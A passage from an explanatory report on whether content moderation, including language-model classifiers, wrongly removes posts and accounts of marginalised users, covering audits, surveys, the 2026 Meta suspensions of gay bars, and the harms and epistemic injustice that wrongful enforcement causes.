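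Most of this gain came from flagging both reclaimed and derogatory uses less often. On average, the estimated chance of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones. For the n-word, the drops were almost the same, at 0.15 and 0.13. For "bitch", the chance fell more for derogatory uses than for reclaimed ones.

F1 hides this because, in this audit, it measures how well a tool finds reclaimed uses. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed, so a tool that flagged nothing would have a precision of 59% and would find every reclaimed use:

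F1 = 2 × 0.59 × 1 ÷ (0.59 + 1) ≈ 0.74

That is better than ShieldGemma's score after the change. A platform could still prefer the new version because it wrongly flags fewer posts, but it should expect to miss more abuse.

The other five tools received a longer prompt that defined "reclaimed" and "derogatory". GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation and Gemma 2 improved, while Llama 3.1 and WildLlama got worse. Unlike the original, the new prompt also told the models to assume, as the annotators had, that the author belonged to the group. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from this information about the author, which a platform often doesn't have.

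The definition had a clearer effect on the models' explanations. Before the change, the models mentioned features of the post such as emojis, hashtags and colloquial language, but afterwards they repeated language from the prompt. "Reclamatory", a word from the new instructions, became the most characteristic term in their reasons for calling uses of the n-word derogatory. Such an explanation can reassure a reviewer or a user even though it contains little information about the post.

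This result comes from one prompt, and a better one might work. Chance and Chang did not test worked examples, which improved precision more in Dorn and colleagues' study than stating the author's identity alone did.

### Four models from 2026

Wang and Song tested four models on 24 and 25 September 2026: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. Companies can use these models to label large amounts of text. Wang and Song did not test the leading models from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, or the systems that now do much of the reviewing at Meta.

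All four models had an overall balanced accuracy between 95% and 97% on HateCheck, a public test set of 3,728 short sentences. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's success rates on hateful and harmless sentences.

To compare groups fairly, Wang and Song used 421 templates that HateCheck repeats for women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. The differences between groups largely disappeared in the 96 harmless templates. The models had seemed to over-flag some groups in the full test mainly because HateCheck includes reclaimed slurs only for those groups.

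This is good evidence that these models don't treat a group's name as a warning sign in simple sentences, but weaker evidence about real posts, which are longer and messier. HateCheck has been public since 2021, so the models may have been trained on its sentences. The 96 templates are also too few to rule out a small gap.

The problem was different on the 325 hateful templates, where some models missed statements about women more often than statements about the other six groups. Hy4 missed 32 of the statements about women, or about 10%, which was 8.3 percentage points above its average for the other groups. The gap was 4.4 points for DeepSeek and 1.6 for GLM. MiniMax missed only two of the statements about women.

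The models' explanations suggest why. They usually mentioned protected status when the target was another group, but often treated the same statement about women as a personal matter. Hy4 classed "I really can't stand women like you" as dislike of an individual, but the equivalent sentence about trans people as hateful. Its reasoning changed in this way in 22 of the 30 templates where it missed the statement about women but caught the equivalent for at least one other group. A model's stated reason may not be what caused its decision, but the decisions were still inconsistent.

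Wang and Song then added HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt. The definition lists sex as a protected characteristic, but the gap for women remained. It doesn't mention immigrants, and one model began to miss more hate against them. A platform that lists protected groups in its instructions could therefore weaken protection for groups it leaves out without strengthening it for the groups it names.

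HateCheck's templates vary the group a sentence targets but not the dialect it is written in, so dialect needs a separate test. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026) cites a 2026 audit in which several language models rated sentences more toxic in AAE than in standard English.

Using a second model to check the first may not help much. All four models got the same HateCheck sentence wrong 9.5 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Many of these sentences were abuse aimed at an individual, which the models labeled as hate speech but HateCheck did not. A platform that bans harassment might want to remove those posts anyway, but for a platform that bans only hate speech, removing them could be a mistake even when all four models agree.

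## Are marginalised users removed more often in practice?

Platforms probably do remove posts by users from some marginalised groups more often, but nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much more often they do so wrongly. Tests of classifiers can't provide one, because thresholds, user reports, reviewers and appeals also affect whose posts are removed. A researcher would need to know what a platform removed, who posted it, and whether each removal was correct. Companies hold most of those records and share few of them. Outsiders have therefore had to ask users, rely on research that employees leaked or companies commissioned, or collect cases one at a time.

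### Asking users

For *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences* (2021), Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues surveyed 909 American adults through Prolific, a company that recruits paid survey participants. They deliberately recruited many people of colour, LGBTQ people and conservatives. Participants said whether, in the past year, a social media site had taken down their content or their account "for reasons you disagreed with".

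Among transgender participants, 46% had lost content and 19% had lost an account, compared with 26% and 10% of cisgender participants. Black participants had lost accounts more often than white participants (16% and 10%), and conservatives more often than moderates (21% and 10%). The table shows the differences in odds after the researchers adjusted for age, income, education and the other traits they asked about. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. If a range includes 1, chance could explain the difference.

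| Group | Odds of losing content | Odds of losing an account |
|---|---|---|
| Transgender, compared with others | 3.22 (2.06 to 5.07) | 4.01 (2.14 to 7.55) |
| Black, compared with white | 1.43 (0.99 to 2.06) | 2.51 (1.51 to 4.17) |
| Conservative, compared with moderate | 1.77 (1.04 to 3.01) | 2.94 (1.48 to 5.94) |
| Lesbian, gay, bisexual or queer, compared with others | 1.17 (0.79 to 1.74) | 1.36 (0.76 to 2.41) |

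Transgender people's fourfold odds of losing an account are higher than the figures of 19% and 10% would suggest. One reason is that the statistical model treated being non-binary as a separate trait, and non-binary participants had 0.35 times the odds of losing an account. For someone who is both transgender and non-binary, the combined odds ratio is 4.01 × 0.35 ≈ 1.4, so the large effect applies mainly to trans men and trans women.

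These are self-reports, which the researchers could not check. People who accept a platform's decision would answer "no", so a group that trusts platforms less could report more removals even if it lost the same number of posts. The model also did not adjust for how often people post, and people who post more have more chances to have something removed. Platforms also did not make all of the decisions. In a second survey, participants attributed 68% of content removals to the platform and about 23% to other users acting as moderators, and some didn't know who was responsible.

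In the second survey, Haimson and colleagues asked people what they had lost to moderation. They analysed 207 answers from conservative, transgender and Black participants, some of whom belonged to more than one of these groups.

| Removed content | Conservative (70 people) | Transgender (66) | Black (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly false information | 20% | 3% | 3% |
| Posts about Covid-19 | 19% | 6% | 2% |
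| Adult content that broke the site's rules | 14% | 5% | 11% |
| Content removed as adult although it followed the rules | 3% | 21% | 8% |
| Insults or criticism aimed at a dominant group, such as men | 1% | 15% | 7% |
| Posts about racism or racial justice | 1% | 6% | 11% |

One transgender participant posted a selfie on Tumblr with their chest taped, which the site's rules allowed. Another said a platform had flagged videos of their cats as sexual. A conservative participant lost access to Facebook for 30 days after writing "I hate LGBT", and told the researchers the statement was simply the truth.

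Conservatives lost more content than moderates, but much of what they described broke the rules. Some of what the other groups lost did too, because Facebook's race- and gender-neutral rules also banned insults to men. The stronger evidence of error is that 21% of transgender participants had permitted content removed as "adult". That is only 14 people, though, and the researchers had to judge most posts from the participants' own descriptions. The researchers disclosed that they were all politically liberal, and a conservative team might have sorted some posts differently.

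### Company records and real posts

In 2019, Facebook's researchers tested proposed rules for disabling Instagram accounts automatically. Under those rules, Black users were 50% more likely than white users to lose their accounts, according to NBC News's *Facebook ignored racial bias research, employees say* (2020). Managers halted the research, as Haimson and colleagues recount, and the company later introduced similar rules without testing them for racial bias. Facebook told NBC that the researchers' method was flawed.

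This finding is more informative than a survey because a company can test a rule on real accounts in a way that no outsider can. But the ratio alone is little guide to how many people would be affected. It would be the same if the rules disabled two in every 1,000 white users' accounts and three in every 1,000 Black users' accounts, or 20 and 30. The published figure also doesn't separate wrongful suspensions from justified ones. It shows that a proposed system would probably have had a disparate impact. Because Facebook decided to stop testing, its managers may not have known whether the system they adopted also had one.

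*Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine in May 2021* (BSR, 2022) offers better evidence about errors. After a recommendation from the Oversight Board, Meta hired the consultancy BSR to study Meta's conduct during that month's fighting in Israel and Gaza. BSR concluded that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user. Meta's software also flagged potentially violating Arabic posts at a much higher rate than Hebrew ones before anyone reported them.

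BSR traced the gap to several decisions. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, so it missed more abuse in Hebrew. Meta also sent some Palestinian posts to reviewers who didn't know the dialect. A contractor's employee added #AlAqsa, a hashtag for a mosque in Jerusalem, to a block list after copying terms from a US Treasury list that named a militant group. BSR found bias but no intent to discriminate.

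Unlike the Instagram research, BSR's review examined past enforcement. The published report says that Arabic speakers lost more harmless posts, but its main weakness is that it gives no error rates, so readers can't tell how large the gap was. It also compares languages, which only roughly match the groups in the conflict.

In *People who share encounters with racism are silenced online by humans and machines*, Lee, Gligorić and colleagues (2024) ran five moderation programs, including large language models, on posts from a social network for neighbours. Both the programs and human users disproportionately flagged posts in which people described racism they had experienced.

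Someone who describes a racist insult often has to repeat it, as the woman on the bus did, which may explain some of the programs' errors. People showed the disparity too, so replacing the software with people would not remove it, which matters for platforms that rely on user reports. But when the researchers rewrote the guidelines, people flagged fewer of these posts, whatever their politics, which suggests that some of the flagging came from uncertainty about what the rules allowed. The researchers ran the programs themselves, so their results show how software judges real posts, but not which posts a platform took down.

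### The gay bars that disappeared from Instagram

In December 2025, more than 50 groups working on LGBTQ rights, abortion access and reproductive health accused Meta of restricting or removing accounts, according to *Meta restores LGBTQ+ Instagram accounts after unexplained suspensions* (Wells, 2026). Similar complaints continued through 2026, many from bars and nightclubs.

By July, at least five gay and queer venues in Sydney and Melbourne had lost Facebook or Instagram accounts. Star Observer's *More Australian LGBTQIA+ Social Media Accounts Shut Down By Meta* reports that the venues received unclear or inconsistent reasons, including "human exploitation", drugs and guns. One venue, The Laird, lost its Instagram account for good after seven appeals, according to DNA's *Your Favourite Gay Venues Are Vanishing From Instagram* (2026). Another, UBQ, found that Meta was flagging every weekly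 event post, and the only obvious thing the posts shared was the phrase "Be here, be Queer".

The same month, Instagram suspended the Stud, San Francisco's oldest gay bar, after at least one user reported it for promoting human trafficking. The post in question was more than a year old and advertised a trans party, according to Metro Weekly (2026). Instagram rejected the bar's first appeal, then restored the account that Saturday. In September it suspended Beaux, a nightclub in the city's Castro district, for the third time in a year. Barmann (2026) reports that the newest account came back the next day without explanation, while the two older ones stayed down.

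In Los Angeles, the accounts of Club Cobra, Club Chico and people associated with them came back in September after the *Los Angeles Times* contacted Meta. A third club, Catch One, regained its Facebook page after a state legislator contacted the company. In San Francisco's South of Market district, some pages came back within a day, some after a public outcry, and some never did, according to *Leather bars have a bone to pick with Meta’s moderation machine* (Jimenez Larios, 2026).

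In October, Savoy, a bar in Orlando, Florida, appealed against an Instagram suspension for "human exploitation", a category that covers trafficking. Instagram replied that the bar had broken no rules and apologised. It then told the bar that it had permanently deleted the account, according to Instinct Magazine's *Instagram Strikes Again* (2026). *Orlando's Savoy gets Instagram back amid wave of Meta suspensions* (Greenberg, 2026) reports that the bar got the account back about ten days after losing it. Meta had already called the suspension a mistake, but some later step in its system failed to act on that decision.

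Anthem, another Orlando club, lost its Instagram account on 20 October, two days after Pride weekend. The notice cited Meta's Community Standards but did not identify a specific post or policy, according to The Advocate's *Why does Meta keep suspending the Instagram accounts of gay bars?* (2026).

In November, GLAAD, Repro Uncensored (which documents suspensions) and the campaign group All Out started a petition. Their counts of affected accounts vary with the period and the kinds of account they include. Star Observer gives an earlier figure of more than 100 LGBTQ and sexual-health accounts. Assigned Media's *Meta has a Censorship Problem* cites Repro Uncensored's count of more than 50 LGBTQ accounts in a single week of November, and All Out's *Hey Meta* refers to "hundreds" worldwide.

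Meta has denied targeting particular communities. A spokesperson told reporters that the company acts on accounts that violate its policies and that people can appeal. *Metas Willkür unterworfen* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that Meta told the German news site netzpolitik.org it gives users reasons, as European law requires. Meta says it disables accounts only for persistent violations or serious safety risks, but some of the people Ströbele Romero describes had never had a post challenged before.

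The restorations are good evidence that Meta made mistakes, especially where it admitted them. When Meta restores an account without explanation after a newspaper calls, it may have found an error or wanted to end bad publicity. Most accounts in a Dutch group that threatened legal action have also returned, according to the research organisation Waag Futurelab, which Wells cites. But the owners in this group had lawyers, so their success doesn't show what share of all suspensions was wrong.

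### What the No Kings case adds

The suspension of No Kings, a protest coalition, from Instagram shows how easily observers can misread the cause. Meta suspended the group's account at about 1:30 p.m. Eastern time on 17 October, during a national day of protest against President Trump. The account was visible again after about 90 minutes, but its administrators couldn't post until after 5 p.m.

Many supporters suspected censorship. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, apologised that evening and said that automated systems had reacted to very frequent posting, sharing or commenting. The group replied that it had posted only a handful of times in the previous 24 hours (Legum, 2026, *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest*). The next day, Stone gave a different cause, writing that Meta's security software had detected a tool based on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, collecting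 information from Instagram in bursts, at about four times the earlier volume.

If the second explanation is right, No Kings was suspended because its account behaved like a program harvesting data, not because a classifier misjudged its posts. A campaign might use such a tool most on a day of mass protest, so a suspension can closely follow a politically important event without being a response to its message. The same could be true of a bar suspended after Pride weekend, when it posts more and receives more attention than usual.

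Meta's second explanation is more specific than its first, but outsiders can't verify either. Legum asked whether the Trump administration or its allies had contacted Meta about No Kings, and the company didn't answer. The question was reasonable because Meta had removed a Facebook page about immigration agents the previous year at the Justice Department's request, but that removal isn't evidence of a request about No Kings.

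In the No Kings case, Meta admitted an error the same day and gave a technical cause the next. Wallace describes the case alongside disputes involving Brazil's president and a candidate for the US Senate, all during election campaigns. Gay bars have mostly had their accounts restored at best, with no explanation of the cause.

### Five possible causes

**Classifier error.** Venues in Australia, San Francisco and Florida all faced accusations of human exploitation or trafficking. Such accusations are unusual, so a shared fault seems more likely than several unrelated mistakes. A classifier trained to find trafficking advertisements might react to features that queer nightlife shares with them, such as adult events, revealing photographs and named performers. UBQ's experience points instead to the older problem of identity terms, but nobody has reported posting the same events without the word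 "queer" to see whether Meta still flagged them.

The two Sydney venues show how hard it is to isolate a word's effect. Palms on Oxford and Tribe @ 231 lost their accounts within an hour of each other, a day after announcing that they were entirely gay-owned, but they had also just linked their profiles. In Berlin, a journalist lost the Instagram accounts of a podcast and an equipment-hire project because Meta had suspended the Facebook account connected to them. Suspending one Sydney account could have taken down the other in the same way. If so, listing both removals would count the same error twice.

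Rules on sexual content may explain some removals. Some of Beaux's last posts before its suspension showed shirtless men at parties. Instagram removed another San Francisco post, which showed two shirtless people in puppy masks, because it "may show sexual activity". If Meta treats photographs from straight clubs just as strictly, the rules may affect gay venues more only because they post more such pictures. If it is more lenient with straight clubs, its error rates are unequal. The rules can't explain every case, since DNA reports that Meta also flagged non-explicit event listings and opening hours in Australia.

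The Stud's owners blame harassers who report drag and trans events for fun, and Index on Censorship quotes a cabaret host who says that performers are "systematically reported". Mass reporting could explain why Instagram objected to a party advertisement more than a year old, since a hostile user might search a bar's old posts for something to report, but new software scanning old posts could produce the same result. In Haimson and colleagues' second survey, only three of the 207 people described mass reporting, but users seldom learn who reported them or how many people did. A false report has no effect unless software or a reviewer accepts it, so mass reporting and classifier error could both have contributed to the same suspension.

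Wrongful suspensions may have risen for everyone because Meta moved much of its reviewing to language models in 2026. Ströbele Romero quotes a business consultant, who also had trouble with Meta's suspensions, as saying that the AI suspends people "for the wildest reasons". The timing only partly fits this explanation, because complaints from LGBTQ groups were already widespread in December 2025, three months before Meta announced the wider use of its new systems. However, Meta had been testing more advanced AI by then, and a bug in late 2025 briefly more than doubled its false positives. Meta has not said which rules or accounts the bug affected.

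**Selective attention.** GLAAD and Repro Uncensored ask LGBTQ users to report suspensions, and LGBTQ magazines publish them. No comparable network collects cases from plumbers or garden centres. With invented numbers, this alone could make equal treatment look very unequal:

| | LGBTQ business accounts | Other business accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 20,000 | 980,000 |
| Wrongly suspended in a year (0.5%) | 100 | 4,900 |
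| Share of these cases that the public learns about | 50% | 1% |
| Known cases | 50 | 49 |

In this example, Meta wrongly suspends LGBTQ businesses and other businesses at the same rate, but LGBTQ businesses own 2% of the accounts and make up half of the known cases. Known cases can also be an undercount. Many small venues have no contact at a newspaper, so the real number of LGBTQ suspensions is almost certainly higher than the number on any campaigner's list.

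Selective attention explains the accusations of human exploitation less well, because publicity affects which suspensions people hear about, but not the reason Meta gives for them. Publicity could still mislead if straight nightclubs receive the same accusation and nobody reports it. On the present evidence, Meta's systems likely have a fault in how they treat nightlife. A particular fault with queer nightlife is plausible but unproven, and a deliberate policy is the least supported explanation. Even GLAAD, in a statement in The Advocate's *GLAAD launches campaign urging Meta to stop censoring LGBTQ+ accounts* (2026), describes a "harmful flaw in its moderation systems", though it also accuses Meta of knowing about the flaw and failing to fix it.

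Replacement accounts also make removals harder to count, because counting accounts, venues or separate errors would give three different totals. Beaux lost three accounts and Anthem lost two. A platform may treat a new account as an attempt to evade the first suspension, so one early mistake could cause several later ones. For Savoy, Instinct Magazine describes a suspension on 20 October, while The Advocate mentions a July post saying that the bar had already lost an account.

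### The missing denominator

Whether 100 wrongful suspensions is a high number depends on how many LGBTQ accounts could have been suspended. The rate would be 1% if there were 10,000 such accounts and 0.01% if there were a million. Judging whether that rate is unusual would require the same figures for other accounts. Campaigners don't have the total number of accounts for either group, and Meta's public statistics don't include them.

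Meta's reassuring figure is that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content that people produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. For an illustrative 300 billion items, the limit works out as:

300,000,000,000 × 0.001 = 300,000,000

Meta could therefore have wrongly removed up to 300 million items in three months without contradicting its statement. The true number may be much lower, since 0.1% is an upper limit.

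The average is also consistent with very unequal treatment. Suppose one group produces 1% of the 300 billion items and wrongly loses 1% of them, or 30 million. If everyone else wrongly loses 270 million of the remaining 297 billion, their rate is about 0.09%. The overall rate is still 0.1%, but the first group's rate is 11 times the others'. Meta publishes no breakdown by group that would rule this out.

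A more basic limitation is that the figure covers pieces of content, while the bars mainly complain about losing their accounts. A company could make very few mistakes per post and still often disable the wrong accounts, because it has far fewer accounts than posts. Judging the suspensions would require knowing what share of harmless accounts Meta disables, both among LGBTQ venues and among similar businesses.

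Each of the five explanations would leave different traces in Meta's records:

| Possible cause | What would test it |
|---|---|
| Classifier error | The scores and alleged violations behind each suspension, with a fresh review by people who don't know the original decision |
| Sexual-content rules | Decisions about similar photographs from gay and straight venues |
| Mass reporting | The number, timing and origin of user reports before each suspension |
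| More automation overall | Monthly wrongful suspensions across all accounts, before and after each change of system |
| Selective attention | Suspension rates for gay and straight venues chosen before anyone knows which will lose their accounts |

Only Meta has the records for the first four tests, but outsiders could carry out most of the last one. Bars advertise whom they serve, so researchers wouldn't have to guess anyone's sexuality. They could list 500 gay venues and 500 straight ones of similar size in the same cities, check their accounts every week for a year, and ask the owners of any accounts that disappeared what Meta had told them. They could then compare the share of each group that lost accounts. If 15 gay venues and five straight ones did, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 4% of the time. The researchers would still have to judge which suspensions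 were wrong and allow for differences in what the venues post.

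## What does wrongful enforcement do to the people it falls on?

People who believe a platform has wrongly removed their posts describe losing audiences and customers, avoiding certain words and subjects, and sometimes giving up posting. Most of the evidence comes from interviews with people researchers chose because they reported such experiences. Such interviews can show how a removal affects someone, but not how often it happens or whether the platform's decision was wrong.

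### Lost audiences and lost income

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *I Got Flagged for Supposed Bullying*, interviewed 60 TikTok users with visual impairments and analysed the interviews with the 20 who had experienced moderation. One woman who hosted live streams came to believe that TikTok was secretly limiting her reach, which users call shadowbanning. Her followers no longer got notifications, so she invited them one at a time. She had to wait for her screen reader, software that reads a screen aloud, to announce each person, whereas a sighted user can scan the list and tap the names.

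Another woman posted a video about her abusive father, with captions that quoted him. TikTok removed it for hate speech almost instantly. She posted the same video without captions and it stayed up, which is good evidence that software had reacted to the captions. Without them, she had to message a friend with a hearing impairment to explain what the video was about.

Some participants had videos removed after answering people who mocked their blindness. The researchers suggest that software detects an angry reply more easily than a sly insult. That is plausible, although a provoked reply can still break a rule.

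A survey suggests that disabled people's complaints go beyond these 20. Ungless, Markl and Ross (2024), in *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities*, questioned 627 people in the UK who had posted on TikTok. In their model, disabled respondents had an estimated 2.3 times the odds of reporting a removal and about 2.7 times the odds of reporting suppression. In a separate test, a greater tendency to post on controversial topics didn't explain the difference. However, only 73 respondents were disabled, and the questionnaire gave very few views as a possible sign of suppression, though a video may also get few views because it is unpopular.

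There is less evidence about financial harm. In *The Burden of Bearing Witness* (Kojah, Thach and colleagues, 2026), the owner of a company that makes prosthetics for transgender people said that Facebook kept removing pictures of its products, even underwear. The bars that Instagram suspended in 2026 lost a place to advertise their events. None of these reports measures lost income. Doing so would require sales records from before and after the enforcement.

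### Guessing at the rules

Mayworm, DeVito and colleagues (2023), in *Content Moderation Folk Theories And Perceptions of Platform Spirit*, interviewed 24 people, 21 in the United States and three in India. All belonged to racial, sexual or gender minorities and had lost a post or account in the past year for reasons they disagreed with. Each had developed what researchers call a folk theory, an ordinary user's explanation of how a system works.

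Instagram removed one woman's swimsuit photo but left up advertisements with more revealing pictures. She concluded that Instagram tolerates "lewd" images when a company pays for them. Instagram also removed a Black woman's post about Black Lives Matter after it drew hostile comments, without citing a rule in its notice. She concluded that Instagram automatically removes anything that enough people report.

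Mayworm and colleagues argue that such theories are valuable even if nobody can prove them, because they point a company to the parts of its system that harm people. This is reasonable, since a company could check whether mass reporting triggers removals. Mayworm and colleagues also say that the theories' existence is enough to prove that platforms fail marginalised users, which goes too far. A widely shared theory shows that people distrust a platform, but their distrust could come from something they read or from a removal that was correct.

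In the British survey, non-binary respondents were more likely than men to think that TikTok's software censors posts about social justice, but they didn't report significantly more removals or suppression of their own posts on the subject. The survey had only 24 non-binary respondents, so it could have missed a real difference. These respondents may also have learned about removals from friends.

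### Altered spellings and self-censorship

Mayworm and colleagues' participants most often responded by avoiding words that name a group or by disguising them with slang, abbreviations and deliberate misspellings. The linguists Kendra Calhoun and Alexia Fawcett have studied altered spellings on TikTok.

Wording chosen to get past moderation software can also obscure a post's meaning for people. One participant worried that euphemisms for transgender topics would confuse some of their intended readers. Someone searching for the ordinary word may not find the post, and a screen reader may garble the substitute.

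*I’m Constantly Getting Comments Like, ‘Oh, You’re Blind.’* (Lyu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 41 blind TikTok users who were women or LGBTQ. Participants said TikTok flagged words such as "blind" and "queer", and some chose different clothes to avoid being flagged. This study and the one on blind users' moderation come from the same interview project and quote at least one of the same remarks, so they aren't independent evidence.

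Self-censorship can also make a platform's error rate look better. In an invented example, software wrongly removes 20% of harmless posts containing identity terms and 1% of other harmless posts. If users notice and stop writing most of the posts with those terms, the overall error rate falls even though the software hasn't changed.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless posts with identity terms | 100 | 20 |
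| Of those, wrongly removed | 20 | 4 |
| Other harmless posts | 900 | 900 |
| Of those, wrongly removed | 9 | 9 |
| Overall false positive rate | 2.9% | 1.4% |

The false positive rate falls by half, although the software is the same. The 80 posts that nobody wrote don't appear in any audit of removals.

The philosopher Kristie Dotson uses the term "testimonial smothering" for a related harm, in which a speaker holds back what she knows because she expects her audience to misunderstand it or react badly. *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi, 2026) applies the term to creators who censor themselves to avoid removal, and proposes measuring it as the gap between what someone could share in safe conditions and what she does share. In the paper's example, the gap is 80 posts. On a real platform it would be very hard to estimate, because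 people also drop subjects when they get bored or know that family members are reading.

### Unpaid work in a crisis

Kojah and colleagues studied people for whom staying silent had worse consequences. They combined interviews with 13 Venezuelan emigrants, nine members of ethnic minorities in Nigeria, and 26 people who create technology for transgender users.

Reuben, a community leader in central Nigeria, photographed children in a camp for people who had fled ethnic violence. He said Facebook suspended him for nudity. Alheri, who documents attacks in the same region and has about 14,000 followers, got a nudity warning after posting a picture of an injured man in hospital wearing only boxer shorts. She now covers injuries with a smiley emoji. Because the warning was about bare skin, covering the wounds may not prevent another one, and it hides part of the evidence she is trying to publish.

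Both had taken on work that the platform's process might have made unnecessary, such as finding a site that allowed pictures of the dead or editing each image before posting. Meanwhile, a local politician found comments in Hausa on X that celebrated a killing and called for more killings. The comments stayed up, and he suspected that the writers used Hausa because X moderates it less.

The Venezuelan interviews show that moderation doesn't cause all such work. One student slept three or four hours a night, mostly because he was coordinating help for people at home. Facebook removed some of his posts about the government, and he suspected that either an official or his frightened mother had reported them. Others hid signs of wealth in case kidnappers targeted their relatives, and a perfectly accurate classifier would not have removed that need.

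### Leaving

Several of Mayworm and colleagues' participants left a platform or stopped posting after a removal. One deactivated her Facebook account after persistent harassment and false reports. A man stopped posting on Reddit after his post about his attention deficit disorder was removed, and the woman who had posted about Black Lives Matter stopped posting on Instagram. Others stayed but posted less, or used only features they thought were safer. *Black Content Creators' Responses and Resistance Strategies on TikTok* (2023), an analysis of creators' videos, found that frustration led some creators to leave, while others resisted or encouraged one another.

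People may rarely leave a platform because of moderation. Only 3% of Ungless and colleagues' respondents, or about 19 people, had stopped using TikTok, and one of them gave too much moderation as a reason. More than half of them said the content no longer entertained them. But the researchers recruited people through a filter for TikTok use, which would tend to miss those who had left long before.

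People whose friends are mostly on one platform can lose those friends if they leave it. Some blind users have set up groups elsewhere as a partial substitute. One participant described a mother who used a TikTok video to invite other mothers with visual impairments to a support group on WhatsApp. The group would continue if TikTok suspended her account, but she needed TikTok to find its members.

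### Hermeneutical and contributory injustice

Philosophers have tried to explain what is wrong with some of these removals beyond the loss of the post. Miranda Fricker (2007) calls it hermeneutical injustice when people cannot understand an important experience, or explain it to others, because society lacks a concept for it and their group had too little part in making shared concepts.

Her best-known example is Carmita Wood, who left a job at Cornell University in the 1970s because of a professor's sexual advances. She had no name for what had happened and struggled to explain her departure when she claimed unemployment benefits. Lin Farley, who taught at Cornell, had heard similar stories from students in her seminar. The women compared experiences and arrived at the term "sexual harassment".

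Dotson (2012) describes a different wrong, contributory injustice, in which a group already has the concepts it needs, but people with more power keep using their own inadequate ones and disregard what the group could contribute. This concept often fits moderation better, since most people who complain about a removal can explain what their post meant.

A transgender man in Mayworm and colleagues' study posted photographs of his chest surgery on Facebook, which removed them for nudity. If he had posted them before transgender people had a common way to describe such pictures as records of medical treatment, he would have felt that the removal was wrong, but neither he nor a reviewer could have said how his photographs differed from other topless ones. This would have been hermeneutical injustice if transgender people had also had no say in what counts as nudity.

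In reality he could explain the difference, and so could many other people. If Facebook had heard the explanation and still treated surgery photographs as ordinary nudity, that would be contributory injustice. But its written rule already exempted them, as he pointed out, so someone at the company had accepted the concept. The enforcement failed to apply it. Dotson's account concerns wilful ignorance, so one promptly corrected mistake would not qualify. Repeated removals after the company knew its system couldn't recognise the exception would come much closer. He has since stopped posting such pictures, even though the rule allows them.

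Contributory injustice is harder to identify when a group disagrees about its own concepts. The Black, LGBTQ and women annotators who judged reclaimed slurs often gave conflicting answers. A company that has to choose between those answers will disappoint some members of the group, and their disappointment alone doesn't show that the company ignored them.

### Can users still compare experiences?

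Wood's story depended on women being able to talk together in a room. In *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice*, Milano and Prunkl (2025) argue that personalised software takes away this kind of chance to compare experiences. When a website profiles its visitors and shows each of them something different, nobody can see what the others see, which they call epistemic fragmentation. A woman who gets only advertisements for badly paid jobs may not know that men see better ones, so she has no reason to suspect discrimination, even if she understands the concept. In their view, this makes it harder to form new concepts, to get institutions to adopt them, and to recognise that an existing concept applies to oneself. Disadvantaged groups suffer most because they are more often the targets of discrimination.

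The argument applies only partly to moderation. Someone whose post disappears generally knows it and can tell others. In 2026, for example, campaign groups collected reports from gay bars that had lost their accounts. Online communities can also create concepts. *Surfacing and Applying Meaning* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) cites research on r/bisexual, a Reddit forum whose members developed terms, jokes and stories to describe experiences that outsiders misunderstood. The word "shadowbanning" also spread among users.

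Demotion is much closer to Milano and Prunkl's case. A creator sees a low view count but not the decision behind it, or how many people the software would otherwise have shown the video to. One of Mayworm and colleagues' participants tried to check by asking friends to "like" posts about transgender politics. Few did, which the participant took as a sign of suppression, but the friends might have ignored the request. Among the British respondents who gave "other" as the kind of content TikTok had suppressed, about a third said they didn't know the reason.

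Sorting users into separate groups can also limit who hears their complaints. Stewart, Cichocki and McLeod (2022) argue in *A Perfect Storm for Epistemic Injustice* that social media divides people into groups that see different information and lose the ability to understand one another. If so, users might discuss a pattern of removals at length among themselves while hardly anyone else learns of it. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers think this separation is overstated.

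Even when users can talk freely, they lack the figures for other accounts that would show whether their removals are unusual. In two of Milano and Prunkl's own examples, the job advertisements and a hospital program that underestimated Black patients' health risks, researchers with data on both groups, rather than the people harmed, found the pattern.

Milano and Prunkl also argue that platforms apply fixed categories with little knowledge of context, and that the people affected have no real way to change those categories. This argument doesn't depend on isolation. The surgery photographs and the camp in Nigeria support it better than they support the claim about fragmentation.

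### Is a statistical error a failure to understand?

A sceptic could say that these philosophers mistake a technical fault for an insult. A classifier doesn't understand any posts, including those it leaves up. A spam filter that discards a wedding invitation has made an error, but it hasn't refused to take the couple seriously. On this view, the way to fix wrongful removals is to build a more accurate classifier, and calling them unjust adds nothing.

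The objection is right about many individual errors. One blind TikTok user held her camera so that her strapless dress was out of frame, and she said TikTok flagged her as an undressed child. Better image recognition might have prevented that error, and nobody lacked the concepts to understand it.

But the philosophers can place the injustice in the institution rather than the classifier, because people decide which categories it uses, which examples it learns from and what happens when a user objects. Milano and Prunkl argue that groups with too few examples in the training data cannot contribute to the model on equal terms. Quaresmini and colleagues add that equal error rates would not rule out injustice. Two groups could each lose 2% of their harmless posts while the company accepts explanations from one group and dismisses them from the other. Or one group could have a lower error rate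 because its members have stopped discussing anything risky.

On this reply, not every disparity is an injustice. A shortage of examples can be an honest oversight, and a company needs some time to learn of it. The disparity is unjust if people still can't correct the system's categories after they have explained the problem. Reuben, the Nigerian community leader, also lost a post in which he joked that "we in Nigeria are crazy". He said Facebook called it racial profiling. A classifier trained on more Nigerian humour might have passed the joke, so the removal was probably a statistical error. But ethnicity and religion divide Nigerian society far more than race does, and a more accurate classifier would not have given Reuben any way to tell Facebook that.

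## What reduces the bias, and does it let more abuse through?

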